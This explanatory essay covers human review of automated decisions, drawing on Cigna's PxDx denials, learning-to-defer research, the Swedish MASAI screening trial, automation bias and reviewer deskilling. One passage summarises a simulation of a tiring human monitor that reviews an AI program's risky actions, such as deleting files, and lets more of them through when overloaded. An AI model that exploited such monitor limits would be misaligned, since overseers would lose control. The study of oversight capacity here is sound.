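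The system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it accepts particular tests and treatments. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a Cigna doctor who reviews claims. Former employees said that the directors signed off these denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. The company gave its directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

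Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, which a single reviewer at the example agency could complete in four weeks. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours. If the true average were ten times the reported one, a doctor would still have had only 12 seconds to consider whether a patient needed a test.

Cigna reached this point by denying small claims it had previously paid without review, not by cutting its reviewers. Former executives said that a conventional denial, with a nurse screening the claim and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims had been cheaper. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save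 about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost, so the denials made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that denials came after treatment, so no patient went without care. In its later formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy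 and other basic information before they approved a denial.

Cigna's account is plausible if the doctor only has to confirm that a code is missing from a list. That takes very little time, but the software has already done it, so the doctor adds almost nothing. Judging whether a patient needed a test requires the medical record. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his record and found that the test had been necessary. This is one case, and ProPublica does not estimate how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Appeals would be a poor guide to that number, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to challenge a PxDx denial.

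The patients' lawsuit has produced one early ruling on what counts as a doctor's decision, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In ruling on the motion, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this promise because doctors used it. The judge disagreed, finding that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

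Cigna also won parts of that ruling. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits and accepted Cigna's evidence that it had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He let the remaining patients argue that Cigna had breached its duties in running their plans, and some of them argue that it had broken a California law that allows only a qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

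*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026, Cigna plan members asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, apparently in the same case. Under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the patients have until 15 March to reply. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. The 1.2-second figure is still an allegation that Cigna disputes, although it comes from the company's own documents.

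## Choosing which decisions a person sees

The example agency's 60 reviewers can handle 7,500 cases each week. If the agency picks those cases at random, the reviewers correct 210 of the 800 wrong decisions. They could correct far more if the cases they opened contained more of the mistakes, so the agency needs a good routing rule, which sends some decisions to a person and lets the rest take effect.

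If reviewers see only the decisions the software is least sure about, the selection doesn't account for how badly a mistake would hurt the person concerned or whether a reviewer could spot it.

### What a review is worth

To decide whether a person should review the rent claim, the agency first estimates the chance that the refusal is wrong. Past cases are a better guide than a confidence score from the software. If caseworkers reassessed 100 similar refusals and found 15 wrong, the estimate is 15%. The agency then quantifies the harm of a wrong refusal, including arrears, late fees and the risk of eviction. It also estimates the chance that a reviewer would correct the mistake. That chance averages 70% across the agency's work, but for this claim it depends on whether the reviewer can look beyond the two income figures.

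Multiplying the three numbers gives the average harm a review prevents. A review is worthwhile if this outweighs the resources it uses, mainly the reviewer's time. The agency should also count the harm reviewers do by changing correct decisions. If they wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions among 7,500 randomly selected cases, they create 72 new errors while fixing 210.

Suppose one decision has a 2% chance of being wrong and would do £10,000 of harm if it were, while another has a 20% chance of being wrong and would do £300 of harm. The expected harm is £200 for the first and £60 for the second. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, reviewing the first decision avoids £140 of expected harm and reviewing the second avoids £42. If a 12-minute review costs the agency £8, both are worth reviewing.

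When there isn't enough time to review both decisions, the agency should compare the harm avoided per minute of review, which is £11.67 for the first decision and £3.50 for the second. A reviewer should see the first before the second, even though the software is far less likely to have got the first wrong. The second should take priority only if reviewing the first would take more than 40 minutes.

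The agency can rank all its decisions this way and work down the list until the 1,500 hours run out. A manager can also use the last case reviewed to estimate the harm from cutting staff. If reviewing that case avoids £3.50 of harm per minute, one more reviewer, with 1,500 minutes a week, would avoid up to £5,250 of harm a week. The manager can compare that with the cost of employing that reviewer.

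These sums depend on how the agency measures harm. The agency has to estimate, partly by judgment, what a mistake would do to the person. The amount in dispute is easier to look up, but ranking by it would put a landlord's £10,000 ahead of a tenant's £300 even if the £300 was her food money for the month. Rough bands of harm are probably good enough, because the ranking only has to separate cases that clearly deserve a reviewer's time from those that don't.

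### How much routing can recover

Suppose the agency's ranking works well enough that the 7,500 cases it selects contain 80% of the wrong decisions. Reviewers then see 640 errors and correct 448. That is more than twice as many as with random selection, but fewer than the 560 that the full team of 160 corrected.

| Share of errors among the 7,500 cases | Errors seen | Errors corrected | Catch rate that brief review of all 20,000 would need to match |
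|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% (random selection) | 300 | 210 | 26% |
| 60% | 480 | 336 | 42% |
| 80% | 640 | 448 | 56% |

Hurried reviewers who spend 4.5 minutes on every case might catch as many errors as random selection would. But to match good routing, they would need to catch 56% of the errors in less than half the time a proper review takes, which is much less plausible. The better an agency's routing, the weaker its argument for reviewing every case briefly.

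The 80% figure is a demanding assumption. It means that 8.5% of the selected decisions are wrong, compared with 1.3% of the rest. The selected cases may also be harder than average, so reviewers may finish fewer of them, although they would skip those with the lowest priority. An agency that ranks cases by harm may correct fewer than 448 errors and still do more good, because it leaves some trivial errors uncorrected to reach serious ones.

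### From Chow's rule to workload limits

The mathematics of routing goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out the general form of Chow's rule, which is to hand over a case when the expected loss from deciding it automatically is at least the loss from handing it over. If every error has a loss of 1 and a handover has a loss of 0.2, the software should decide only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the software needn't know its exact chance of being right. Cases at 88% and 96% are treated the same because both are above the threshold.

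Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities near the threshold. Chow assumed that these were available, but they usually aren't. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong. Fumera and colleagues proposed using different thresholds for different classes of case. A benefit agency could do this by requiring more certainty for a refusal than for an approval.

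Chow's rule also treats every handover as equally useful, whoever receives the case. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, which accounts for human errors as well as the software's. In later versions for teams, the software decides a case if it is more likely to be right than any of the reviewers, and otherwise passes it to the reviewer most likely to be right. A payroll problem would go to someone who knows payrolls. But if one caseworker is better than the software and all her colleagues at everything, the rule sends her every case.

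*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds limits on each person's work. Most of the team works at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Their method, DeCCaF, uses one model to estimate whether an application is fraudulent and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A separate program then assigns a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's limit. Managers can change the limits for each batch to allow for sickness and leave. The method can also be trained on ordinary records in which only one analyst decided each case.

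The experiment used a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts reviewed the applications that another model had flagged. Alves and colleagues tested two levels of flagging and three ways of weighting the two kinds of error, with 25 variations of each combination. DeCCaF did clearly better than the alternatives in five of the six combinations and reduced the weighted total of errors by 8.4% on average. In the sixth, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

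This is a useful gain from rearranging work among the same people, but the analysts were simulated and their accuracy did not fall as they worked. The experiment also weighed errors from a bank's point of view. In its main setting, one missed fraud counted as much as about 17 honest customers wrongly refused an account. A benefit agency that copied those weights would send its reviewers to look for overpayments and leave many wrongful refusals unexamined.

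Alves and colleagues give two warnings that matter to an organisation losing staff. Some versions of learning to defer train the software to specialise in the cases it will keep, at the expense of those it will pass on. If reviewers then leave, the software has to decide the cases it handles badly. Good routing can also make the best reviewers look worse, because they get the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving each reviewer some randomly chosen cases, so that managers can compare reviewers fairly.

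Research in 2026 has modeled reviewers more realistically. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's accuracy change as her workload builds up, and sets lower and upper limits on that workload. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found in a simulation that sending every action to a reviewer who tires let through more of the AI software's dangerous actions than sending only some. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies a system that must learn who is good at which tasks while it assigns them, within long-run limits such as staffing.

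*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of sending a case to a person depend on how busy the reviewers already are, which fits the queues described earlier better than Chow's fixed cost does. The system also gets feedback on whether a decision was correct only if somebody reviews it. If an agency trains its routing on its own reviews and the ranking wrongly treats one kind of claim as safe, nobody opens those claims, and the agency collects no evidence of the error.

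### The rules organisations use

Few organisations calculate the harm avoided per minute of review for every case. Many use simpler rules, which are easier to explain to staff and the people affected, but each rule leaves some errors unreviewed.

An organisation can sort decisions into tiers by how much is at stake and how easily it could reverse a mistake. Canada's federal rules for automated decisions do this for whole systems, requiring more human involvement where the effects are serious or hard to undo. At the example agency, a caseworker might review every decision that could lead to somebody losing their home. This rule protects the people with most to lose, even when the software gives a high confidence score. But it misses small errors that build up, such as an overpayment of £15 a week that becomes a debt of £780 after a year. It can also waste time, because many high-stakes decisions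 are plainly correct.

Another approach is to automate approvals and have people decide the refusals. Canada's immigration department has done this with routine visitor visa applications. Software can find an applicant eligible, but an officer still checks whether there are other grounds to keep them out, and only an officer can refuse. If 30% of the example agency's decisions are refusals, reviewing all 6,000 takes 1,200 hours and leaves 300 hours for other cases. The rent claimant's file would be among the 6,000. The hiring manager in the ICO's example did roughly the reverse, giving rejected candidates the least attention.

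Approval-only automation is a good starting point where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval. However, reviewers do not see the people whom the software wrongly approves, and in a benefit system some of them will later have to repay money they have spent. Reviewers can also miss a tenant whom the software approves for too little, since her file counts as an approval. The bank experiment has a similar gap, because analysts never see a fraudulent application that the model fails to flag. People whom the software does not approve also wait longer, including those who turn out to be eligible. If they come disproportionately from one country or group, the delay is unfair even when every final decision is right. Reviewers may also start to suspect applicants just because their files were sent for review.

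Under a confidence threshold, people review the cases in which the software's confidence score falls below a set level. This rule is attractive after a staff cut because the organisation can adjust the level to match its reviewers' hours. However, it misses errors the software makes with high confidence. In the rent claim, the software had a rule for conflicting incomes, so it may have assigned full confidence to using the higher figure. A wrong wage could look even more reliable if the agency had copied it from the tax records onto the claimant's form, because the two sources would then match.

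Errors made with high confidence scores also tend to come in groups. If a payroll company changes its software and enters thousands of people's wages twice, every resulting refusal may get the same high score. An agency can test its scores by checking whether about 5% of the decisions made with 95% confidence are wrong. But scores that were accurate last year may not be accurate after the benefit rules change, and a lower threshold won't catch mistakes that get the highest scores.

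Even ranking by expected harm has this weakness if it relies on the software's confidence to estimate the chance of error. Random selection gives every wrong decision a 37.5% chance of reaching a reviewer, while routing gives most of them a higher chance but never selects some kinds. The agency should therefore combine these rules by giving priority to refusals that are hard to reverse, ranking the rest, and reserving some reviews for cases chosen at random. Random cases will produce fewer corrections per hour, but without them reviewers can't find out what the ranking misses.

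### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The strongest test of routing comes from medicine. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers followed what happened to patients after software reduced the number of times doctors read their scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were about 7% of the total.

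The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more. Radiologists first read these images without the marks, then looked at the marks. They could see the risk score throughout. They were instructed to call back women in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to analyse mammograms from 342 women, and these mammograms went through the standard process.

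In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 44.2% fewer readings in the group with software than in the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692). Radiologists still found more cancers in the software group, 338 compared with 262, or 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

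The lighter reading could find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman's clear screening result and before her next screening, or within two years of her last screening. They had decided in advance that the new method would pass if it was followed by at most 20% more of these cancers than standard reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed the trial's test. The interval includes an increase of up to 18%, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position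 paper by an expert panel, describes the fall as non-significant. The trial gives good evidence that the new method was not much worse on this measure, but does not prove that it prevented interval cancers.

Screening with the software detected 80.5% of the cancers, counting those found later, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Screening with the software also needs far fewer readings, but the trial can't show how much of the improvement in detection came from the routing and how much from the marks on the images.

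The radiologists also kept disagreeing with the software, calling back only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk 1% despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues credit these judgments with keeping false alarms low. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had been reading screening mammograms for more than five years, so the trial reduced readings while keeping experienced staff. An agency that dismisses its most experienced reviewers and then introduces routing cannot assume the same result.

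The software still gave low scores to some of the cancers that mattered most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms, included the version used in MASAI. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had a single reading. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, but the share for interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%. An agency could see the same pattern if it judges a software update by the errors its reviewers already catch.

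### When errors never come to light

Every woman in MASAI had at least one radiologist read her mammogram. The trial removed the second reading for most women, but the example agency would remove the only review for 12,500 people a week. The trial may offer some support for dropping the second of two checks, but it offers much weaker support for dropping the only one.

The researchers could also find out about many of the mistakes, because a cancer that screening misses usually causes symptoms eventually, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. But interval cancers are an imperfect measure of error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31.1% and nothing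 abnormal in the rest, so a more careful reader would probably not have caught most of these cancers.

A benefit agency has no equivalent of the cancer registry. If the rent claimant gives up and moves in with her sister, the refusal stays on record as a correct decision. An employer rarely learns that a rejected candidate would have done the job well. When such an organisation reduces review, its recorded errors may fall simply because fewer people are checking decisions. The routing model may also appear to improve, because its training data include none of the mistakes it failed to send to reviewers.

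MASAI's researchers also checked for harm before they finished. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that they analysed the first 80,033 women and reported the results as evidence that detection had not fallen. An agency could run a similar check while it still has 160 reviewers. It could randomly assign some claims to full review and others to the new routing rule, then have experienced caseworkers decide a sample from both groups again, including claims that no reviewer had opened. This is harder to arrange after the review team has been cut. With 60 reviewers, fully reviewing even 1,000 claims for comparison would take 200 of the 1,500 hours available that week.

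## Why reviewers approve wrong decisions, and what helps

In the example agency's calculations, reviewers are assumed to correct 70% of the wrong decisions they open and approve the other 30%. In the rent case, a wrong approval would mean that a caseworker read the file and let the refusal stand. She may have trusted the software's income figure, or lost the skill of working out a claimant's income herself. She may also have stopped looking for mistakes because she rarely finds one, or been too tired or hurried to look properly. A manager needs to know which of these happened, because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

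### Trusting the output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), a survey of the research and of 41 government policies, finds that it affects experts as well as beginners. People follow wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The caseworker would be doing this if she approved the refusal despite the odd wage pattern on her screen. People also fail to act when the system raises no alert, so if the software underpays a tenant without flagging her file, a reviewer may not help her either.

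Police have accepted wrong facial recognition matches that they had the means to check. Officers in London judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, although nobody had told them to follow the software's advice. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. Neither case shows how often officers would have picked the wrong person without the software.

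Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify the system's output. Software can also change a decision without anyone deferring to it, by shifting how much weight people give to different factors. In experiments with simulated court cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score. Similarly, a benefit reviewer who sees a fraud score first may focus on the claimant's honesty when she should be considering payroll dates.

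The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of real applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. They earned more if the chosen applicant did well at adding up numbers or repaid more money. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" program that favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program could lead them to discriminate.

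The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when a program's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

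Although the professionals rejected much useful advice, the discriminatory program still biased their decisions. Professionals deciding alone had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared among those using the fair program, while those using the discriminatory one discriminated against women and against Italians.

A high override rate therefore doesn't show that an agency's reviewers are catching errors, because they may be overriding correct decisions. The experiment is a limited guide to casework, since the professionals saw only six facts about each applicant and could not look anything up. It shows what people do with advice they can't check, and a reviewer given no time for enquiries is in the same position.

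### Errors too rare to expect

People also miss things because they have stopped expecting them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

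Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, not just student volunteers.

There is some disagreement about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) accepts that people speed up when targets are rare, but reports that many of the misses disappear if they can correct their last answer. On this account, searchers often notice the target just after pressing the wrong button. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes the misses to drifting attention instead. Both explanations could apply to a reviewer who has approved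 thirty sound refusals in a row.

The example agency's error rate of 4% is much closer to Wolfe's rare condition than to the common one. If a software update cut the rate to 1%, the catch rate might well fall too. Suppose it fell from 70% to 50%. The old team of 160 would then leave 100 wrong decisions a week uncorrected, compared with 240 before the update. Claimants as a group would be better off, but each hour of review would correct far fewer errors, and a reviewer would be less likely to notice when a claimant had received a wrong decision.

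Good routing means reviewers see mistakes more often, which may keep them more alert. But the agency also picks cases at random from the remainder to find errors the ranking misses. With the ranking described earlier, only 1.3% of these cases are wrong, so this is where reviewers are most likely to overlook an error.

The rarity of each kind of error also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, but spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

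The double payroll entry could easily be that rare. At 0.15% of decisions, it would affect 30 claimants a week, and about 11 of them would be among 7,500 randomly chosen cases. Each of the 60 reviewers would then see one roughly every five weeks. The effect may be smaller for benefit claims than for picture searches, because a caseworker can go through a file line by line, but she loses that advantage if she only glances at it.

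### Too many cases

A reviewer who is alert and expects mistakes can still run out of time or energy. The patent examiners' work got worse when they had fewer hours, but that does not show whether reviewers also do worse when they are tired, for example on the fortieth case of the day compared with the fourth, if they have the same number of minutes for each.

Turan modelled that second problem with 125 actions, some of them dangerous, that an AI program might take on a computer, such as deleting files. Another program scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to a human reviewer. She catches every dangerous action she is sent until she reaches her capacity, a set number of reviews. Each review after that lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

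Dangerous actions go through without review if the program sends a reviewer too few actions, and she approves them because she is tired if it sends too many, so the best share lies somewhere in between.

| Reviews before she starts to tire | Share of actions best sent to her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
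| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

More capacity helps a great deal, but sending everything remains the worse choice in every row.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. He acknowledges that the result follows from this assumption, since a reviewer who can only get worse as she works must at some point do harm by taking on more cases. The model also has her start out perfect and leaves out breaks. The example agency can't use it to work out how many cases a day are too many. To Turan's knowledge, nobody has yet measured such a curve for people who review the actions of AI programs.

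The model still gives reason to doubt that universal review is the cautious choice. If the agency's 60 reviewers checked all 20,000 decisions, each would open about 333 files a week, up from 125. The agency could test whether its own reviewers miss more errors near the end of a shift than early on, provided it sends them similar cases at both times.

### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence that working with AI erodes skill comes from Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, looked at four centres where doctors had begun using software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The doctors still did some procedures without it. The study measured how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, and compared only unaided procedures from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

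Before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 unaided procedures (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Because nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, something else may have changed between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points to workload. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that somebody with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their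 habits instead.

Osmani's objections weaken the case against AI, but they offer little reassurance to an organisation that is cutting staff. If the cause was workload, the study is evidence that giving people too many cases is dangerous. Patients were still worse off if the cause was habit. A separate eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had the software, as though they were waiting for it to point something out.

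A Norwegian trial then found no clear lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither these six nor the seven less experienced doctors had clearly got better or worse.

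The two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some patients in the same months as they used the software on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the software. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) The Norwegian trial was also small. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, and six doctors found growths less often than at the start, while five found them more often.

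A benefit agency resembles the Polish centres more than the Norwegian ones, because its software runs all day and its reviewers always use it. If the Polish result is real, the loss would affect the cases where a reviewer has to notice something the software has not flagged.

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found growths in 31.9% of procedures before they had the software, 39.5% while they had it, and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjustment, the last rate was no real improvement on the first. The software helped them while they used it, but there was no clear sign that it had improved their own ability to find growths. An agency that replaces experienced caseworkers with recruits should not count on the recruits to learn the work by reading the software's answers.

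### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green draws a much more radical conclusion from the research on automation bias. He argues that an organisation could fully comply with a policy that calls for "meaningful" oversight and still not protect anyone. Among the 41 policies he surveyed, those that call for it generally specify people who can override the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. These criteria are close to the ICO's.

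The three requirements are that reviewers can override the software, understand it, and weigh the evidence independently. People can already override it in most high-stakes settings, but they tend to do so badly. In several parts of the United States, judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations meant to help people understand the software can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias stops people from weighing the evidence independently.

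Green also argues that requiring human review does harm if reviewers can't correct the software. The requirement reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a system it could not otherwise defend, while shifting the blame for errors onto junior staff. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. He thinks officials should improve a program or stop using it if they trust it only because people will often override it. He would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

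Some reviewers do catch errors, though. Green himself cites a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which examined faulty scores from a tool that helped child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. The staff overrode many of the errors. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial also often overruled the software. Both groups knew the work well and could compare the software's output with other information.

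Much of Green's evidence comes from a harder task than reviewing the rent refusal. A judge who overrides a risk score is predicting whether somebody will commit a crime or miss a court date, and can't check the answer at the time. The rent refusal depends on a fact about the past, which one call to the employer would settle. People are probably better at correcting errors they can check, but the Detroit arrest shows that they don't always try. Reviewers who don't have time to call have to guess.

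Green's strongest point is that review can't excuse bad software. Even with good routing, the agency's 60 reviewers would leave 352 wrong decisions uncorrected each week. A better attitude among reviewers couldn't bring that number close to zero, because 160 of the errors would be in files that nobody opens. The agency has to be able to defend using the software despite those errors. Green's evidence justifies his demand that agencies measure what their reviewers catch, but it doesn't justify giving up on review, which in this example would leave another 448 people a week with the wrong result.

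### Designing the reviewer's screen and task

Changing what reviewers see and do takes an agency less time than hiring and training new reviewers. Researchers have tested some of these changes much better than others.

One option is for the reviewer to judge the case before she sees the software's answer, so that her first judgment can't depend on it. The Swedish radiologists did this with the software's marks, although the trial can't show how much it helped. In a reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers suggested that techniques that force people to think first might help restore critical judgment, but said that the field still needed good clinical trials.

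Experienced reviewers may judge each case themselves anyway if they have the time. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee software that graded students' tests graded every test themselves and compared their marks with the software's. Some later suggested focusing on the tests where they expected the software to do worst, such as those with full marks, no marks or an unusual answer, or on students who could fail by a few points.

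Deciding every case from scratch takes more time. If it raised the agency's average review from 12 minutes to 15, the 60 reviewers could handle 6,000 cases a week instead of 7,500. If cases were selected at random, reviewers would need to catch 87.5% of the errors in the cases they reviewed, up from 70%, to correct as many as before. With good routing, the required rate would be lower, because the cases they drop are the least important. A quicker option is to hide only the part of the output most likely to mislead. The rent reviewer could enter the claimant's monthly income from the payslips, and only then see the figure the software used.

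The screen can also show the evidence behind a decision, which is different from explaining the software's score. The professionals in the European experiment saw a plus or minus beside each fact about an applicant, showing how it had affected the program's grade. These marks showed how the program had reached its answer but gave them no way to check whether it was right. For the rent claim, this kind of explanation would show that high earnings counted heavily towards refusal. The useful evidence is six months of wages in a row, with double pay in one month and none in the next.

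An experiment with court cases provides good evidence that a well-designed aid can make review faster without making it less accurate. In a default judgment, a court rules against somebody who has not responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt, so nobody in court is likely to point out the claimant's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people checking whether such cases meet each legal requirement, such as proof that the person agreed to the debt. With the tool, their accuracy rose by 6.0% and the average time per requirement fell by more than 25%. They also showed no sign of missing more of what they were looking for. The time saving was not statistically significant for two of the harder-sounding requirements, agreement to the debt and the chain of ownership behind it. The experiment tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show which feature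 helped.

Many systems require a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees. Approving then takes one click while overriding means writing a paragraph, so reviewers have an incentive to approve in a busy week. Requiring a short reason either way would remove that incentive. The question should be specific, such as which document confirms the claimant's income, because reviewers soon fill an empty box with stock phrases. At 30 seconds a case, this would take 62.5 hours a week across 7,500 cases, the time needed for about 312 reviews. None of the experiments described here tested whether giving reasons makes reviewers more accurate. The stronger argument for requiring reasons is that managers can then see why people override. In the European experiment, professionals overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences, which nobody could have spotted from a count of overrides.

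Those professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing that guidance, along with data on each person's performance.

A timer on the approve button would probably do little to help rushed reviewers catch wrong decisions. Becker and colleagues list several ways researchers have tried to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the tendency to miss rare targets, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Filming people improved their performance in general but did not help them with rare targets in particular. Adding a second searcher worked in some studies but not in others.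 Becker and colleagues had more success when they planted extra targets, much as an agency might plant errors among the decisions its reviewers check.

A daily limit on cases makes more sense than a timer because it reduces tiredness and removes the reward for rushing. The agency can also make approvals easy to take back by holding all letters until the evening and giving reviewers a button to reopen a file. If many misses are slips that reviewers notice a moment later, this would let them correct some of them with very little extra work.

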